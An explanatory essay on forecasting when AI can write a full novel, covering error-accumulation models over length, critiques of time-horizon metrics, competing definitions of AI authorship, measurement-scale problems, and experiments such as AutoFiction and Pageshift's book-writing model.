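The simplest model of why length might matter gives every section the same risk. Suppose a model writes a sound 1,000-word section with probability p, where "sound" means free of any mistake serious enough to spoil the book. Suppose also that mistakes in different sections are independent. The chance that all 90 sections are sound is then p multiplied by itself 90 times:

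P(sound novel) = p<sup>90</sup>

If each of 90 sections independently has probability p of being good, the chance that all of them are good is p<sup>90</sup>. This is about 40% at p = 0.99 and 1% at p = 0.95. For an even chance, p has to be 0.5<sup>1/90</sup>, or about 0.992, which means an average of one bad section in 130.

If the chance that a section is sound rose from 0.95 to 0.99, someone reading single sections would hardly notice, but a 90-section novel would be about 40 times as likely to be sound. On this model, AI novels could suddenly get much better while AI prose improved slowly. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length an AI can manage at a given success rate, so going from one section to 90 takes about six and a half doublings. That would take nearly four years at the rate METR first measured, or about two years at the latest rate. Both estimates assume that errors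 in fiction fall as fast as errors in software, which nobody has shown.

Toby Ord, of the University of Oxford, proposed the formal version of this model to explain METR's results. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same risk of failing in each minute of human working time, however far it has already got. Success then declines like a radioactive substance:

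P(success) = 2<sup>−t/T</sup>

where T is the 50% time horizon, or the agent's half-life. This explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's.

Under the model, an agent's 80% horizon should also be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the two were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough in such noisy data. The 99% horizon should be only about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. A model with an even chance of writing a sound 90,000-word novel could therefore write only about 1,300 words, the length of a long school essay, with 99% reliability.

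More direct evidence comes from experiments that vary the length of a task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested 36 combinations of models and tasks. In 28 of them, the best fit was geometric decay, the pattern produced by a constant risk of failure per step. In the others, performance fell at a threshold, and strong models were almost perfect until they reached it. Some failures in long fiction, such as the "repetition spiral" at the end of one book-writing model's longest outputs, look more like a threshold than a constant risk.

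### Where the constant-error model goes wrong

People did better on METR's long tasks than a constant risk of failure predicts. They succeeded about half the time at an hour and a half, so a constant risk would give a success rate of about 0.4% at 12 hours, but the measured rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, although mixing the results of people with different abilities could produce the same pattern.

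By February 2026, Ord had changed his mind about AI agents as well. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts another analyst's finding that a more flexible curve fits better:

P(success) = exp(−(t/s)<sup>k</sup>)

The constant s sets the time scale. The risk is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task continues if k is below 1. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. These values come from software tasks, so the table applies them to a 90-section novel only as an illustration.

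| Chance that the first section is sound | Constant risk (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1% | 47% | 76% |
| 0.99 | 40% | 86% | 95% |

The value of k matters more than the quality of the first section, but METR's data isn't enough to determine it. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of success against length can't show whether the risk falls during a task. A constant risk within each task can produce the same curve if some tasks are harder than others. For example, if a model writes equal numbers of romance novels and family sagas, and each section is sound with probability 0.999 in the romances and 0.95 in the sagas, then 46% of its novels will be sound, nearly all of them romances. The average probability for a section, about 0.97, would suggest only one in ten.

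Another assumption is that p stays the same in a longer text. Zhao tested this with two open models on an artificial task in which a program could check every step. In all four experiments, models that had to complete twice as many steps did worse on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Much of the effect came from the longer lists that the models had to read. If fiction is similar, a test of 1,000-word stories overstates how well a model will write the first 1,000 words of a novel.

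Revision makes a sound book more likely. At p = 0.95, a 90-section draft contains four or five bad sections on average. An editor, human or machine, who found and repaired 85% of them without adding new mistakes would raise the chance of a sound book from 1% to about 50%. Readers also forgive a good deal. If they would accept a novel with up to five bad sections, the unrevised draft has a 70% chance of being good enough. The result therefore depends heavily on what counts as finished, and a forecaster who treats the first draft as the final text will be too pessimistic.

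So far we have treated each section as sound or unsound by itself. But two sections that are each fine can contradict each other, as when a character is an only child in one chapter and has a sister in another. Ninety sections form 90 × 89 / 2 = 4,005 pairs. If each pair had a one in a thousand chance of a contradiction, independently of the others, the book would have a 2% chance of containing none. A ten-section story has only 45 pairs, so its chance would be 96%. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of pairs, so in this model the difficulty grows much faster than the word count.

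That is probably too pessimistic, because most pairs of sections have no facts in common. A writer can also keep a complete record of the story so far, so that each new section has to agree with one document instead of up to 89 earlier sections. This brings the number of checks back down to about 90. Several harnesses keep such a record, and counts of plot holes in generated books test more directly whether it works.

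A book can pass all these checks and still be dull. The constant-error model explains why a long book might fail them, but dullness is hard to add to the model because it doesn't have to come from a mistake in any one section. A chapter of quiet conversation may be a relief after a battle but tedious after five similar chapters.

### Whether time measures difficulty at all

Adam Scholl (2025), in *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, objects to measuring difficulty by working time at all. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to get through the Northwest Passage, but it would be strange to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. Digging a canal across Mexico by yourself is difficult in a different way from persuading Vladimir Putin to end the war in Ukraine, and Scholl doubts that hours are a sensible unit for both. Writing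 has the same problem, since a poem and a product manual may each take a week but be difficult in different ways.

Scholl also thinks that the choice of tasks makes the models look more capable than they are. If a computer can check the answer, somebody already knows what a solution looks like. Such problems tend to be easier, and companies can train their models on them directly. He compares extrapolating from these tasks to forecasting the moon landing from Paleolithic canoeing records. People built canoes before spaceships, but knowing that order would not have helped anyone predict when spaceships would arrive. If essays are like the canoes, knowing that models began writing them in 2023 does not help predict when models will write novels.

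One of several replies to Scholl compared time horizons to scaling laws, the regular fall in prediction error as models grow. No theory explains why lower error should bring so many useful abilities, but the pattern has been reliable. METR's trend was also similar for its messier and tidier tasks, though few of the tasks were very messy. Scholl considered these checks narrow for a trend that people use to predict world-changing abilities. The comparison with scaling laws works better for software than for books, because METR has measurements from many models, while the progression from essays to novels has only a few steps and people dispute the dates of most of them.

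Scholl had also suggested that a good measure of ability should help describe people, and he couldn't think of a sense in which Isaac Newton had an unusual time horizon. Another commenter answered that AI may have different bottlenecks from people, just as working memory limits human thought but might hardly matter to aliens who had far more of it. This is a good argument against measuring novels by working time. A novelist spends many hours typing and rereading old chapters to check what happened. A model with a million-token context window can process the whole manuscript at once and generate it in minutes, so the hours a person needs to write a novel may have little to do with what makes it hard for a model.

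### A scale without a natural unit

Even if all writing tasks did lie on one line, a forecaster would need a unit to say how far away the novel is. Test scores can rank models without showing how far apart they are. One degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on a thermometer, but one point on a test isn't always the same difference in ability. Someone who answers six math questions out of ten is probably better at math than someone who answers four, but not 50% better.

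Time horizons probably don't solve the problem. Two hours is twice as long as one, but ability doesn't seem to be proportional to the horizon. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719. If ability were proportional to the horizon, this one upgrade would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which is hard to believe. Counted in doublings, the upgrade is 1.3, compared with about 13 between GPT-2's horizon of two seconds and Opus 4.5.

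Measuring progress in doublings seems more sensible, but then the explosive growth disappears. Each doubling corresponds to about six more percentage points on METR's tasks, so the same results form a fairly straight line on one chart and a steep curve on another. One explanation is that the time people need rises exponentially as tasks get harder for them, which would partly account for the exponential curve.

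Doublings may not be equal steps in difficulty either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling adds the same difficulty. Tasks that take humans about 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take about two. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are a factor of ten. The same could be true of word counts. A 10,000-word novelette is a factor of ten from both a 1,000-word essay and a 100,000-word novel, but it could be much closer in difficulty to one than to the other.

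Forecasting is still possible despite this argument. The order of the rungs could still be right, and early thermometers were useful before anyone had a good theory of temperature. Forecasters can also avoid the problem by predicting something concrete, such as what people will pay for a model's work or whether it can pass a particular test. Marcus and Brundage did the latter when they bet on Pulitzer-caliber books, without having to measure how much more ability such a book takes than an essay.

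### Whether a novel is a long short story

The calculations with 90 sections treat a novel as many short texts that have to fit together. *A long-novel coordinate system, used in reverse*, an essay by an engineering student in China, rejects this picture. The student reads novels at eight layers, which are prose, narration, structure, character, the world of the story, theme, genre and what stays with the reader years later. In the student's view, a short story has no structural layer because it doesn't need one, while a long novel has to move through phases that each bring new kinds of problems, and its central conflict has to change, for example from a private matter into a social one.

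The student finds this layer weak in AI novels, which read like "an indefinitely extended middle." A supporting character who returns in chapter 47 may also match his description from chapter 3 but not seem to have lived through anything in between. A section-by-section check could miss both faults, because no single section has to contain a mistake.

If the student is right, the constant-error model multiplies the wrong probabilities. The essay argues that the layers are largely independent and that strength in one rarely makes up for weakness in another. An AI model that handled each of the eight layers with probability 0.9 would succeed with the whole book 43% of the time, and making its individual sections more reliable would do little to improve the structure.

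The essay also offers the explanation that a published novel contains the results of its author's structural decisions, but not the decisions or the drafts behind them. A model trained on finished books may learn what a turning point looks like without learning why it belongs in that chapter. The student cites experiments with LongWriter, in which the length a model could write depended on the length of its fine-tuning examples. Many models in that work struggled to get past 2,000 words. But developers can train on longer examples, so this result doesn't show that novels are out of reach.

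The student acknowledges that the evidence is mostly personal reading plus a few published findings. Vocabulary in books shifts over stretches about as long as a chapter, which is some evidence against the student's view. The essay mostly criticizes text that a model writes without explicit planning. A harness can plan the phases of a book before the model starts writing it, but if a person supplies the plan, a human may still be doing the hardest part of the novel.

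## What "AI can write a novel" could mean

In 1993 Scott French, a self-taught programmer, published *Just This Once*, a novel whose subtitle credited it to a computer. French had fed his Macintosh material from two of Jacqueline Susann's bestsellers, and the program made choices such as when a character might try to steal a lover. He estimated that the program wrote half of the book, he wrote a quarter, and they wrote the rest together (Roanoke Times, 1993).

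For more than 30 years, people have therefore had grounds to say that AI can write a novel, and French's figures don't settle whether the claim was true. To test it, someone first has to decide how long the book must be, how much a person may contribute to the premise, outline, selection and editing, and how good the result has to be. The standard could be a finished book, a publishable one, one that sells, a prize winner or the equal of the best human novels. The tester also has to set a budget and decide whether to judge a typical attempt or the best of many, and whether readers may know that the author is a machine.

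Length looks like the easiest of these choices because SFWA already sets a minimum of 40,000 words, but a word count doesn't specify the kind of book. In *The Computer Generation of Novels*, Montfort (2023) argues that there is no one kind of novel and so no one kind of computer-generated novel. He finds it hard even to identify the first one, since a 1970s research project on "automatic novel writing" never produced a novel, and a 1984 book credited to a program called Racter includes poems and drawings. Montfort's own program generated *World Clock*, which has 1,440 episodes of somebody reading somewhere, one for each minute of a day, and a judge who expects a plot would probably reject it at any length.

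### The human share

Word count is a poor measure of what a person contributed to a book. The plan for *Death of an Author* called for a computer to generate 95% of the text, but Marche worked out the plot himself. He pasted ChatGPT's output into Sudowrite, another AI writing tool, and had it make almost every passage more conversational. For similes, he used a third system and refreshed the screen until he liked one, such as a comparison of the smell of coffee to fog burning off a field. Marche made nearly all the decisions, even though software produced nearly all the words. He concluded that he was legally the author, but that it would be inaccurate to say he wrote the book.

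Claims that no human was involved also need checking. AI Central describes three detective novels for which the only human decision was supposedly "buddy cop mystery with humor". But according to the same post, the point of view went wrong in the early chapters, so the owner had AI rewrite them. He also had a model look for plot holes in each manuscript and regenerate the affected chapters. AI did the rewriting, but a person noticed that something was wrong and decided how to fix it.

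Amazon and the Authors Guild draw the line on AI authorship in different places. Amazon KDP's *Content Guidelines*, which cover self-published books, count text as AI-generated if an AI tool created it, even if the author then edited it substantially. If the author only got ideas from AI and wrote the text alone, the book is "AI-assisted" and Amazon doesn't require disclosure. The Authors Guild, which certifies books as "Human Authored", allows only a trivial amount of AI text, and it considers an AI-developed plot contrary to the spirit of the certification even if a person wrote every sentence.

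A planned competitor, Authortegrity, will have a looser standard. According to Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?*, it will count a book as human-authored if people created at least 50% of the content. By French's figures, *Just This Once* would barely qualify if the jointly written quarter counts as human, and would fail otherwise.

SFWA's *AMENDED RULES for the Nebula Awards (NEW!)* explains that the association first excluded works "wholly" written by a language model, then changed this to "wholly or partially" on the same day. Under the first version, an author who rewrote one chapter of an AI novel could have argued that it was eligible. Japan's Hoshi Award admits AI-assisted stories, but the label covers very different uses of AI. Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature* lists three AI-assisted winners from 2026. One author apparently used AI only to name a fictional disease, while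 another started from material by ChatGPT and rewrote it extensively.

Even a full record of the work may not show how much a person contributed. Nanjing University collected such records in a 2026 contest for history papers written with AI, which attracted nearly 900 undergraduates. Ziniu News's *Results of Nanjing University's "I Write History with AI" Essay Contest* (2026) reports that some entrants handed in a few pages of exchanges with the AI and a lightly edited paper it had generated in one click, while others documented more than a hundred pages of exchanges for a paper of about ten pages. The judges found that these records made their job harder, because they still couldn't tell how much of the thinking was the student's. It is probably easier to set limits on a person's contribution in advance than to measure it afterwards.

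### Attempts and budgets

If each draft independently has a chance q of being good enough, the chance of getting at least one good draft in n attempts is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>

In the constant-error model, an AI that writes each section soundly with probability 0.95 has a 1% chance of producing a sound 90-section novel. With fifty attempts, its chance of producing at least one rises to 39%, almost the same as the chance for a much better model, with a probability of 0.99 per section, in a single attempt. A contest that showed judges only the best draft would hardly distinguish the weaker model with fifty attempts from the better model with one.

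Someone also has to pick out the good draft. Fifty drafts of 90,000 words come to 4.5 million words, which would take about 300 hours to read at 250 words a minute. An editor could abandon the worst drafts early, but choosing would still be a substantial human contribution.

The argument for allowing many attempts is that people get them too. Marcus's *superhuman agi is not nigh* says that some of the most skilled humans can write Pulitzer-caliber books "at least occasionally", and novelists throw away plenty of drafts. Allowing many attempts seems fair if the question is whether AI can do something at all. But the typical result is a better guide for someone who wants to know what they will get when they ask for a novel.

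Money matters less than reading time. The detective novels cost about $20 each, so 50 would cost about $1,000. The bet between Marcus and Brundage has a suggested computing budget of a million dollars per task and also allows ten weeks. That budget would pay for 50,000 novels at $20 each, but one person reading full-time for ten weeks could finish only about 67.

### One book under six definitions

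Suppose an editor gives a harness a one-line premise about two brothers who inherit a lighthouse and disagree about selling it. The harness writes 50 drafts of 90,000 words. The editor reads them all, keeps the best, corrects a few names and cuts some repetitive pages. A publisher that doesn't know that AI wrote the book accepts it. None of the other 49 drafts is publishable, and nobody thinks the chosen one deserves a major prize.

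| "AI can write a novel" means that | Result | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| AI can produce a story of at least 40,000 words | Pass | The book has 90,000 |
| A novel exists that is AI-generated under Amazon's rules | Pass | Later edits don't change the category |
| AI can write a book that a publisher will accept | Pass | A publisher accepted it |
| A system can turn a premise into a publishable novel with no further human help | Fail | The editor chose and corrected the draft |
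| At least half of an AI's attempts are publishable | Fail | Only one in 50 was |
| AI can write a Pulitzer-caliber novel with little or no human involvement | Fail | The book isn't good enough |

Two people could agree about everything that happened and still disagree about whether AI can write a novel. The fifth definition doesn't depend on the book itself, because the same text would have passed if 30 of the other drafts had been publishable.

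The fourth failure might be easy to fix. The system would pass if another program chose the draft, nobody corrected the names, and the publisher still accepted the book. To pass the sixth test, the system would have to write a better novel, and the judges would also have to decide whether 300 hours of reading counts as little human involvement.

SFWA would disqualify the book from the Nebulas however good it was, so the lack of an AI winner there is no evidence about ability. Knowing who wrote a book can also distort ordinary readers' verdicts. AI Central's owner released the detective novels three weeks apart so that the pace wouldn't reveal the automation, but had also promoted them online as AI-written. A commenter regretted that this had ruined a blind test.

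### Cookbooks and two kinds of essay

The usual list also assumes that kinds of writing can be ranked in a single order of difficulty, and cookbooks are a good counterexample. *What I learned building an AI book publisher* (Benson, 2026) describes a project that has generated 53 of them. Each starts from a title, a back-cover description and some notes on the author's voice, all short enough to fit together on a book cover. Benson chose cookbooks because he considers them about the easiest test of long-form writing for a language model, and "a bit of a cheat".

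His first reason is that the chapters of a cookbook depend very little on one another, so the system mainly has to avoid repeating the same tropes. His second is that even cookbooks written by people mostly select existing recipes and adapt them to a particular taste or diet, which language models do well. A mystery novella is much shorter than many cookbooks, but its ending has to agree with clues from the first chapter.

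Even cookbooks, the easiest kind of book, took work. Benson wrote the first program by hand, and it took a series of editorial passes to stop the chapter introductions from repeating themselves. He got 53 books from more than 500 attempts, but many of those attempts were new editions of the same books as he improved the software, so one in ten isn't a true success rate. The Taiwanese cookbook is officially on its 13th edition but actually on about its 200th. Benson defends the recipes, but he doesn't think the books are worth printing yet.

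The word "essay" causes a different problem because it covers both a school exercise and an attempt to think something new. AI has clearly managed the first. Wang Tao, who organized the Nanjing contest, concluded that undergraduates could use AI to produce respectable academic papers even in a rush, and that course papers are losing their value as a test of students. But whether an essay "earns a high grade" depends a good deal on who grades it. In the contest, human experts gave a median score of 80 and an AI grader gave 86, and the experts differed among themselves by more than 20 points on 38 papers (18%).

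The second sense goes back to Michel de Montaigne, the 16th-century French writer who gave the essay its name. O'Shea (2023), in *Thank you ChatGPT for exposing the banality of undergraduate essays*, describes Montaigne's essays on odd subjects such as thumbs and cannibals as efforts to see the world anew, and wants student essays to return to that spirit. Roy, in *No One Else Can Speak the Words on Your Lips*, argues that AI can't write this way. For Roy, an essay is a struggle to work through a problem, whereas a prompt starts from what the person already knows. Even an AI agent's step-by-step reasoning, in Roy's view, serves a goal fixed in advance.

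Roy's argument is about how a text is produced, so no essay could refute it, however good. A test would need a narrower question, such as whether experts find an idea in the essay that is both new to them and right. Models have done worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which suggests that this standard is harder for them to meet, although judging an argument isn't the same as writing one. AI may therefore have become able to write essays in 2023 in one sense, while it is still unclear whether it can in the other.

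A routine romance novel could therefore be easier for AI than ten original pages. Writing tasks form what mathematicians call a partial order, in which only some pairs can be ranked, here by difficulty. An original essay is harder than a school exercise, and a well-constructed novel is harder than any one of its chapters, but these rankings don't determine whether the original essay is harder than the novel.

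### Series, serials and encyclopedias

The list can continue past the novel, but writing more words doesn't always take more ability. A series does seem to require something a single novel doesn't, because each book has to follow from the earlier ones without repeating them. The second outline for AI Central's detectives came out too similar to the first, because the same model had worked from the same background documents. The owner solved the problem by having a different model outline book three, with summaries of the earlier volumes for continuity. Many successful detective series repeat their plots, however, so readers may demand less novelty than critics do.

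Web serials run for hundreds of short episodes, and readers often follow them as they appear. MJbae's *Awesome Novel Studio* presents a harness for writing such fiction and explains why one episode of 5,000 characters is easy to write but 300 of them, or 1.5 million characters, are not. A character who is tough in episode 50 can become indecisive by episode 200, or a price can change from one episode to the next. Some plot threads begin in episode 100 and end in episode 250. Any two episodes could contradict each other, and 300 episodes form 44,850 pairs, about 11 times as many as the 90 sections of a novel.

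Before each new episode, the harness collects the timeline and the characters' situations from the previous two. This would catch a changed price if the old one was recent, but not a contradiction with something 150 episodes back unless the overall plan included it. MJbae reports that a novel from the harness has a publishing deal but doesn't give the title, so outsiders can't check how well the method works. MJbae also admits that prose can be technically correct and still lifeless.

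Serial publication also makes revision harder. A novelist who thinks of a better ending can go back and change the beginning, but a serial's readers have already read the beginning. But a serial can also be a string of nearly separate adventures, in which case episode 300 may be no harder to write than episode 3. SFWA's rules allow a serial to be treated as one work or as separate works, since members can nominate either the whole serialized novel or a single published part.

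Writing an encyclopedia is mostly the same task repeated. Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025 with hundreds of thousands of AI-written articles, is far longer than any novel, but a model can write the article on Portugal without having seen the one on penguins. Mistakes also do less damage than in a novel. If 99% of the articles are sound and people consult them all equally often, 99% of lookups go well. But if one chapter in a hundred makes a novel's plot incoherent, the whole book is much worse.

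Unlike fiction, an encyclopedia has to be factually accurate, but so does a single short obituary. Writing a million sound articles would be better evidence of a model's reliability than writing one, but it would be little evidence of whether the model could sustain a plot.

### What a ranking leaves out

Even if we agreed on one order, from school essay to short story to novel, a forecaster would still lack a rate of progress. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) explains why. It classifies scales by how much one can change the numbers without losing information.

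On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers matters, so any change that preserves the order is allowed. The standard example is the Mohs scale for minerals, which runs from 1 for the softest to 10 for the hardest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that equal gaps between Mohs numbers don't correspond to equal differences in hardness. On an interval scale, equal gaps do correspond to equal differences. The only changes allowed are multiplying every number by the same positive constant and adding the same constant to every number, as in the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

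A list of writing tasks is ordinal, and the consequences for forecasting are easy to see. Suppose, for illustration, that AI mastered the school essay in 2023 and the short story in 2025, and that ability rises at a constant rate. The date for the novel then depends entirely on how we number the tasks:

| Essay, short story, novel | Points gained per year | Predicted date for the novel |
|---|---|---|
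| 1, 2, 3 | 0.5 | 2027 |
| 1, 2, 10 | 0.5 | 2041 |
| 1, 5, 6 | 2 | Mid-2025 |

All three numberings put the tasks in the same order, so the order gives no reason to prefer one. Equal steps feel natural only because we usually count 1, 2, 3.

This problem arises in practice in education research. *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3* (Bond and Lang, 2013) rescaled American children's reading scores without changing the children's order. In one of its two data sets, plausible rescalings turned apparent growth in the gap between Black and white children into a decline. In the other, they greatly reduced the growth. If the direction of a trend can depend on the scale even when thousands of children take the same tests, a trend through three kinds of writing is weak evidence.

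Stevens didn't want to ban such calculations. Psychologists routinely averaged ordinal scores, and he saw that the results were often useful, but he warned that they would be wrong to the extent that the steps were unequal.

*On Measurement Scales* (Larroulet Philippi, 2021) goes further and argues that the division into ordinal and interval scales is too coarse. A researcher may know that the steps are unequal but also that none is three or more times as large as another. This isn't enough for an interval scale, but it rules out many possible numberings. In the example above, the step from essay to short story took two years, so the step to the novel would take between eight months and six years. That range is wide, but it excludes 2041. But nobody has shown that the steps between kinds of writing are within a factor of three of each other.

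Rough milestones can still be informative without assuming how far apart they are, provided that people state the criteria in advance. If AI passes a well-defined test in 2027, every forecast that put it in the 2040s was wrong. Some comparisons between models also hold whatever numbers we assign to the milestones. For example, a model that passes every test another model passes, plus one more, has done better on that set of tests.

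The bet between Marcus and Brundage shows how hard it is to write a good criterion. One of its ten tasks is to translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the task's structure, the two men softened and clarified it. The AI would have to translate 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and get all 20 right, and the papers could rely only on results already in existing computer libraries or within easy reach of them. The task for books is still just to write Pulitzer-caliber ones, with no specified number of attempts or required success rate.

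Benson thinks that current models are already good enough to write the next great novel, and that a suitably skilled person could build a harness for one kind of fiction, such as coming-of-age romance, in about a year of full-time work. He expects people would want to read the results. To make this prediction testable too, he could promise ten romances, each written from a back-cover description with no human choosing between drafts, and predict that regular readers of the genre who don't know the author will finish at least five.

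## Experiments that generate whole books

A harness for coming-of-age romances, like the one Benson has in mind, would first have to get a whole book out of a model that may stop after a few thousand words. Developers have tried having the model write the book in pieces and join them, or training it to write more in a single response.

### Getting past the output limit

Two early systems, Re3 (2022, short for "recursive reprompting and revision") and its successor DOC, aimed to write stories of a few thousand words. They had a model write an outline, expand it and then turn it into prose one passage at a time. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* points out a weakness in this design. The model finishes the outline before it writes any prose, so if it then gives a character a limp in chapter 2, the outline for chapter 9 won't mention it.

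Many models could write only about 2,000 words in one response because they had been fine-tuned on short examples. LongWriter (2024) used a plan-and-write system to produce long examples and fine-tuned models on them. The resulting models could write more than 10,000 words in one response.

Models could not reliably write at book length. In *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models each instruction five times and compared the lengths of the results. The tasks ranged from 5 chapters to 500, or up to 100,000 words. As the target rose, every model fell far short of it. For an 8-billion-parameter version of LongWriter, the standard deviation of the length reached 103% of the average, so one attempt could be several times as long as another. Asked for a story of 100 sections, GPT-4o mini averaged seven sections and 959 words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet varied very little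 between attempts, stopping after two sections and about 176 words.

*Scaling Long-Form Story Generation* tested two newer models, both from 2026, by asking for a 10,000-word story in one response. Only 21% of first attempts by DeepSeek-V4-Flash came within 20% of that length, compared with 74% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The output limit was 32,768 tokens, more than twice what the story needed, although the models' reasoning used up some of it.

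NSTAgent, the harness in the same work, gets around the problem with a word counter. The model first plans the story as a list of chapters with target lengths, using 10 chapters for 10,000 words and 40 for 100,000. It then writes one chapter at a time. If a chapter misses its target by more than 20%, the harness rejects it, reports the actual length and has the model try again. No response has to contain more than one chapter, so the output limit hardly matters. A 100,000-word story took about 260 calls to DeepSeek-V4-Flash and cost $1.32. DeepWriter writes book-length non-fiction, using outside material that it retrieves.

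### AutoFiction stage by stage

*AutoFiction*, from the University of Maryland, spends about a hundred times as much on a novel. It gives every job to a coding agent that can read, search and write files without supervision. The table shows the setup for the project's most recent novels.

| Stage | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | Describe the book to write | A person |
| Outline | Plan the chapters | Claude Opus 4.6 |
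| Drafting | Write all the chapters in parallel | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Chapter review | Criticize each chapter | GPT-5.4 |
| Whole-book review | Look for problems in the full manuscript | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Cross-chapter audit | Search for repetition and inconsistency | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Revision | Repair structure and prose | GPT-5.4 |
| Dialogue revision | Rewrite speech | Claude Opus 4.6 |

Because the agents draft the chapters at the same time, the one writing chapter 12 can't consult the finished text of chapter 11. Continuity therefore depends on the outline, and the later stages have to find any mistakes. During the audit, an agent uses a text-search tool to count how often a pattern occurs across the manuscript, which is more accurate than a model's estimate from reading the book. The system then collects all the criticisms and passes them to the agents that revise.

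The review and revision stages can run more than once. With two rounds, an 18-chapter novel takes about 200 jobs and costs $120 to $250 at list prices. Only 18 of those jobs should be first drafts, so most of the work is criticism and rewriting. The researchers divided this work between the models by trial and error. In their tests, Claude found more real problems in whole manuscripts. They also gave Claude the dialogue because it had written the original voices.

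Nobody edited the text of the novels, but the researchers wrote premises, improved the prompts, fixed software faults and sometimes restarted failed runs. This comes close to meeting the strict definition, which requires a system to turn a premise into a novel with no further human help. Improving the prompts after seeing earlier books is still a kind of help, but it is spread over all the later books.

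According to the *AutoFiction* conference summary, readers who gave early comments on the project's 41 books found interesting descriptions and concepts, but the books often failed in long-range coherence and prose quality. Readers complained about repeated ideas, distracting details and weak dialogue.

The reviewing agents are supposed to catch repetition and flat dialogue, so these complaints could mean that the reviews don't work well. But many of the 41 books come from earlier versions of the system that lacked some stages. The summary also includes no reader numbers and no comparison with human novels, so the comments are better evidence of the kinds of faults in the books than of how bad they are.

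### Learning from reconstructed plans

AutoFiction uses general-purpose models and concentrates on the harness, while Pageshift Entertainment trained a new model. Published books don't come with their authors' plans, so the company's researchers reconstructed plans for about 6,000 public-domain books, as they describe in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*.

Language models divided each chapter into scenes, summarized each scene in bullet points and scored it from 0 to 100 on seven qualities, such as action, dialogue and pacing. They then combined the scenes into chapter summaries, and the chapter summaries into a description of the whole book, with its story arcs, characters, style and the rules of its world. Finally, a model made up a request a user might have sent to get that book. Some of these requests include deliberate spelling mistakes because real requests contain them.

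Training ran in the opposite direction. Given only the request, a 14-billion-parameter model learned to write a plan for the book and then the first chapter. For each later chapter, it learned to write a plan and then the text. The prose it had to reproduce was always the human author's, and the plans made up about 39% of the training material. The researchers started from a model without assistant training because assistants learn to be honest and direct, while fiction needs characters who lie and narrators who withhold information.

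A reconstructed plan is still a summary of the finished book, so it leaves out the endings that the author tried and threw away.

The researchers compared their model with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 360 prompts, 240 for original fiction and 120 for fan fiction. They used seven tests based on narrative theory. In each test, a language model extracted information from the chapter, and fixed rules decided whether the chapter passed.

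| Test | What the chapter has to do | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Setup becomes live problem | Turn the background into a source of trouble | Pageshift |
| Same goal stays active | Keep an early goal relevant to later choices | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Blocked goal triggers response | Make characters adapt to obstacles | Pageshift |
| Mystery remains unresolved | Leave important questions open | Pageshift |
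| Initial situation is clear | Show who is involved and what is happening | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Viewpoint control holds | Keep it clear whose perspective this is | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Exposition is motivated by local need | Explain things when the reader needs them | Pageshift |

Pageshift's model beat GPT-5.5 on all seven. The most striking result is on unresolved mysteries, where it passed 32.2% of the time and the other two each passed less than 8% of the time. The researchers suspect that assistants give the answer away because their training rewards resolving uncertainty. This is plausible, though their own model also failed about two times in three.

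The comparison covers only first chapters, where leaving a mystery open is easiest to justify, though the story must eventually resolve it. Pageshift was also testing its own model, using prompts and tests it had designed. The results suggest that a small specialized model can write openings with some strengths that much larger assistants lack.

The company's results for whole books are weaker. Its researchers scored how well each chapter followed its plan, on a scale from 1 to 7 that they converted to percentages. The average was 73.1% for the first chapter, 65.4% for the second and 50.8% for the last, about the middle of the scale. They consider this too low for reliable book-length writing.

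Some of the user's request gets lost even earlier. For original fiction, the model's initial short preview scored 93.7% for following the request, but the book plan scored only 54.2% for following the preview, and the first chapter 39.2% for following the book plan. Fan fiction scored lower at every step. AutoFiction's method of going back to check looks like a sensible remedy for this drift, though nobody has combined it with this kind of planning.

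### Why AI stories get worse toward the end

Human readers noticed a similar decline in stories by older models. In *Towards A “Novel” Benchmark*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave 500 stories to eight experienced readers of literature, who marked well-written and badly written passages without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them. The good passages in the AI stories were mostly in the first 40% to 60% of the text, while the human stories stayed good throughout. The researchers called the AI pattern "high-starting, low-ending."

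This is partly because the later chapters repeated the earlier ones. GPT-4o's English stories scored 4.83 out of 5 for grammar, the same as stories the researchers had collected from the web. But GPT-4o's stories scored 2.78 for variety of language, compared with 4.18 for the web stories. Repetition is hard to see in a single passage, so a test on short extracts would have missed most of it.

The stories were 3,000 to 12,000 words long in English, so none was close to the length of a novel. Wang and colleagues think the pattern explains why models do well at shorter creative tasks. But they recorded each passage's position as a share of the story, so we can't tell how many words a model can write before the quality declines. If quality declines because the model runs out of plot halfway through, a better outline would help more than a better memory.

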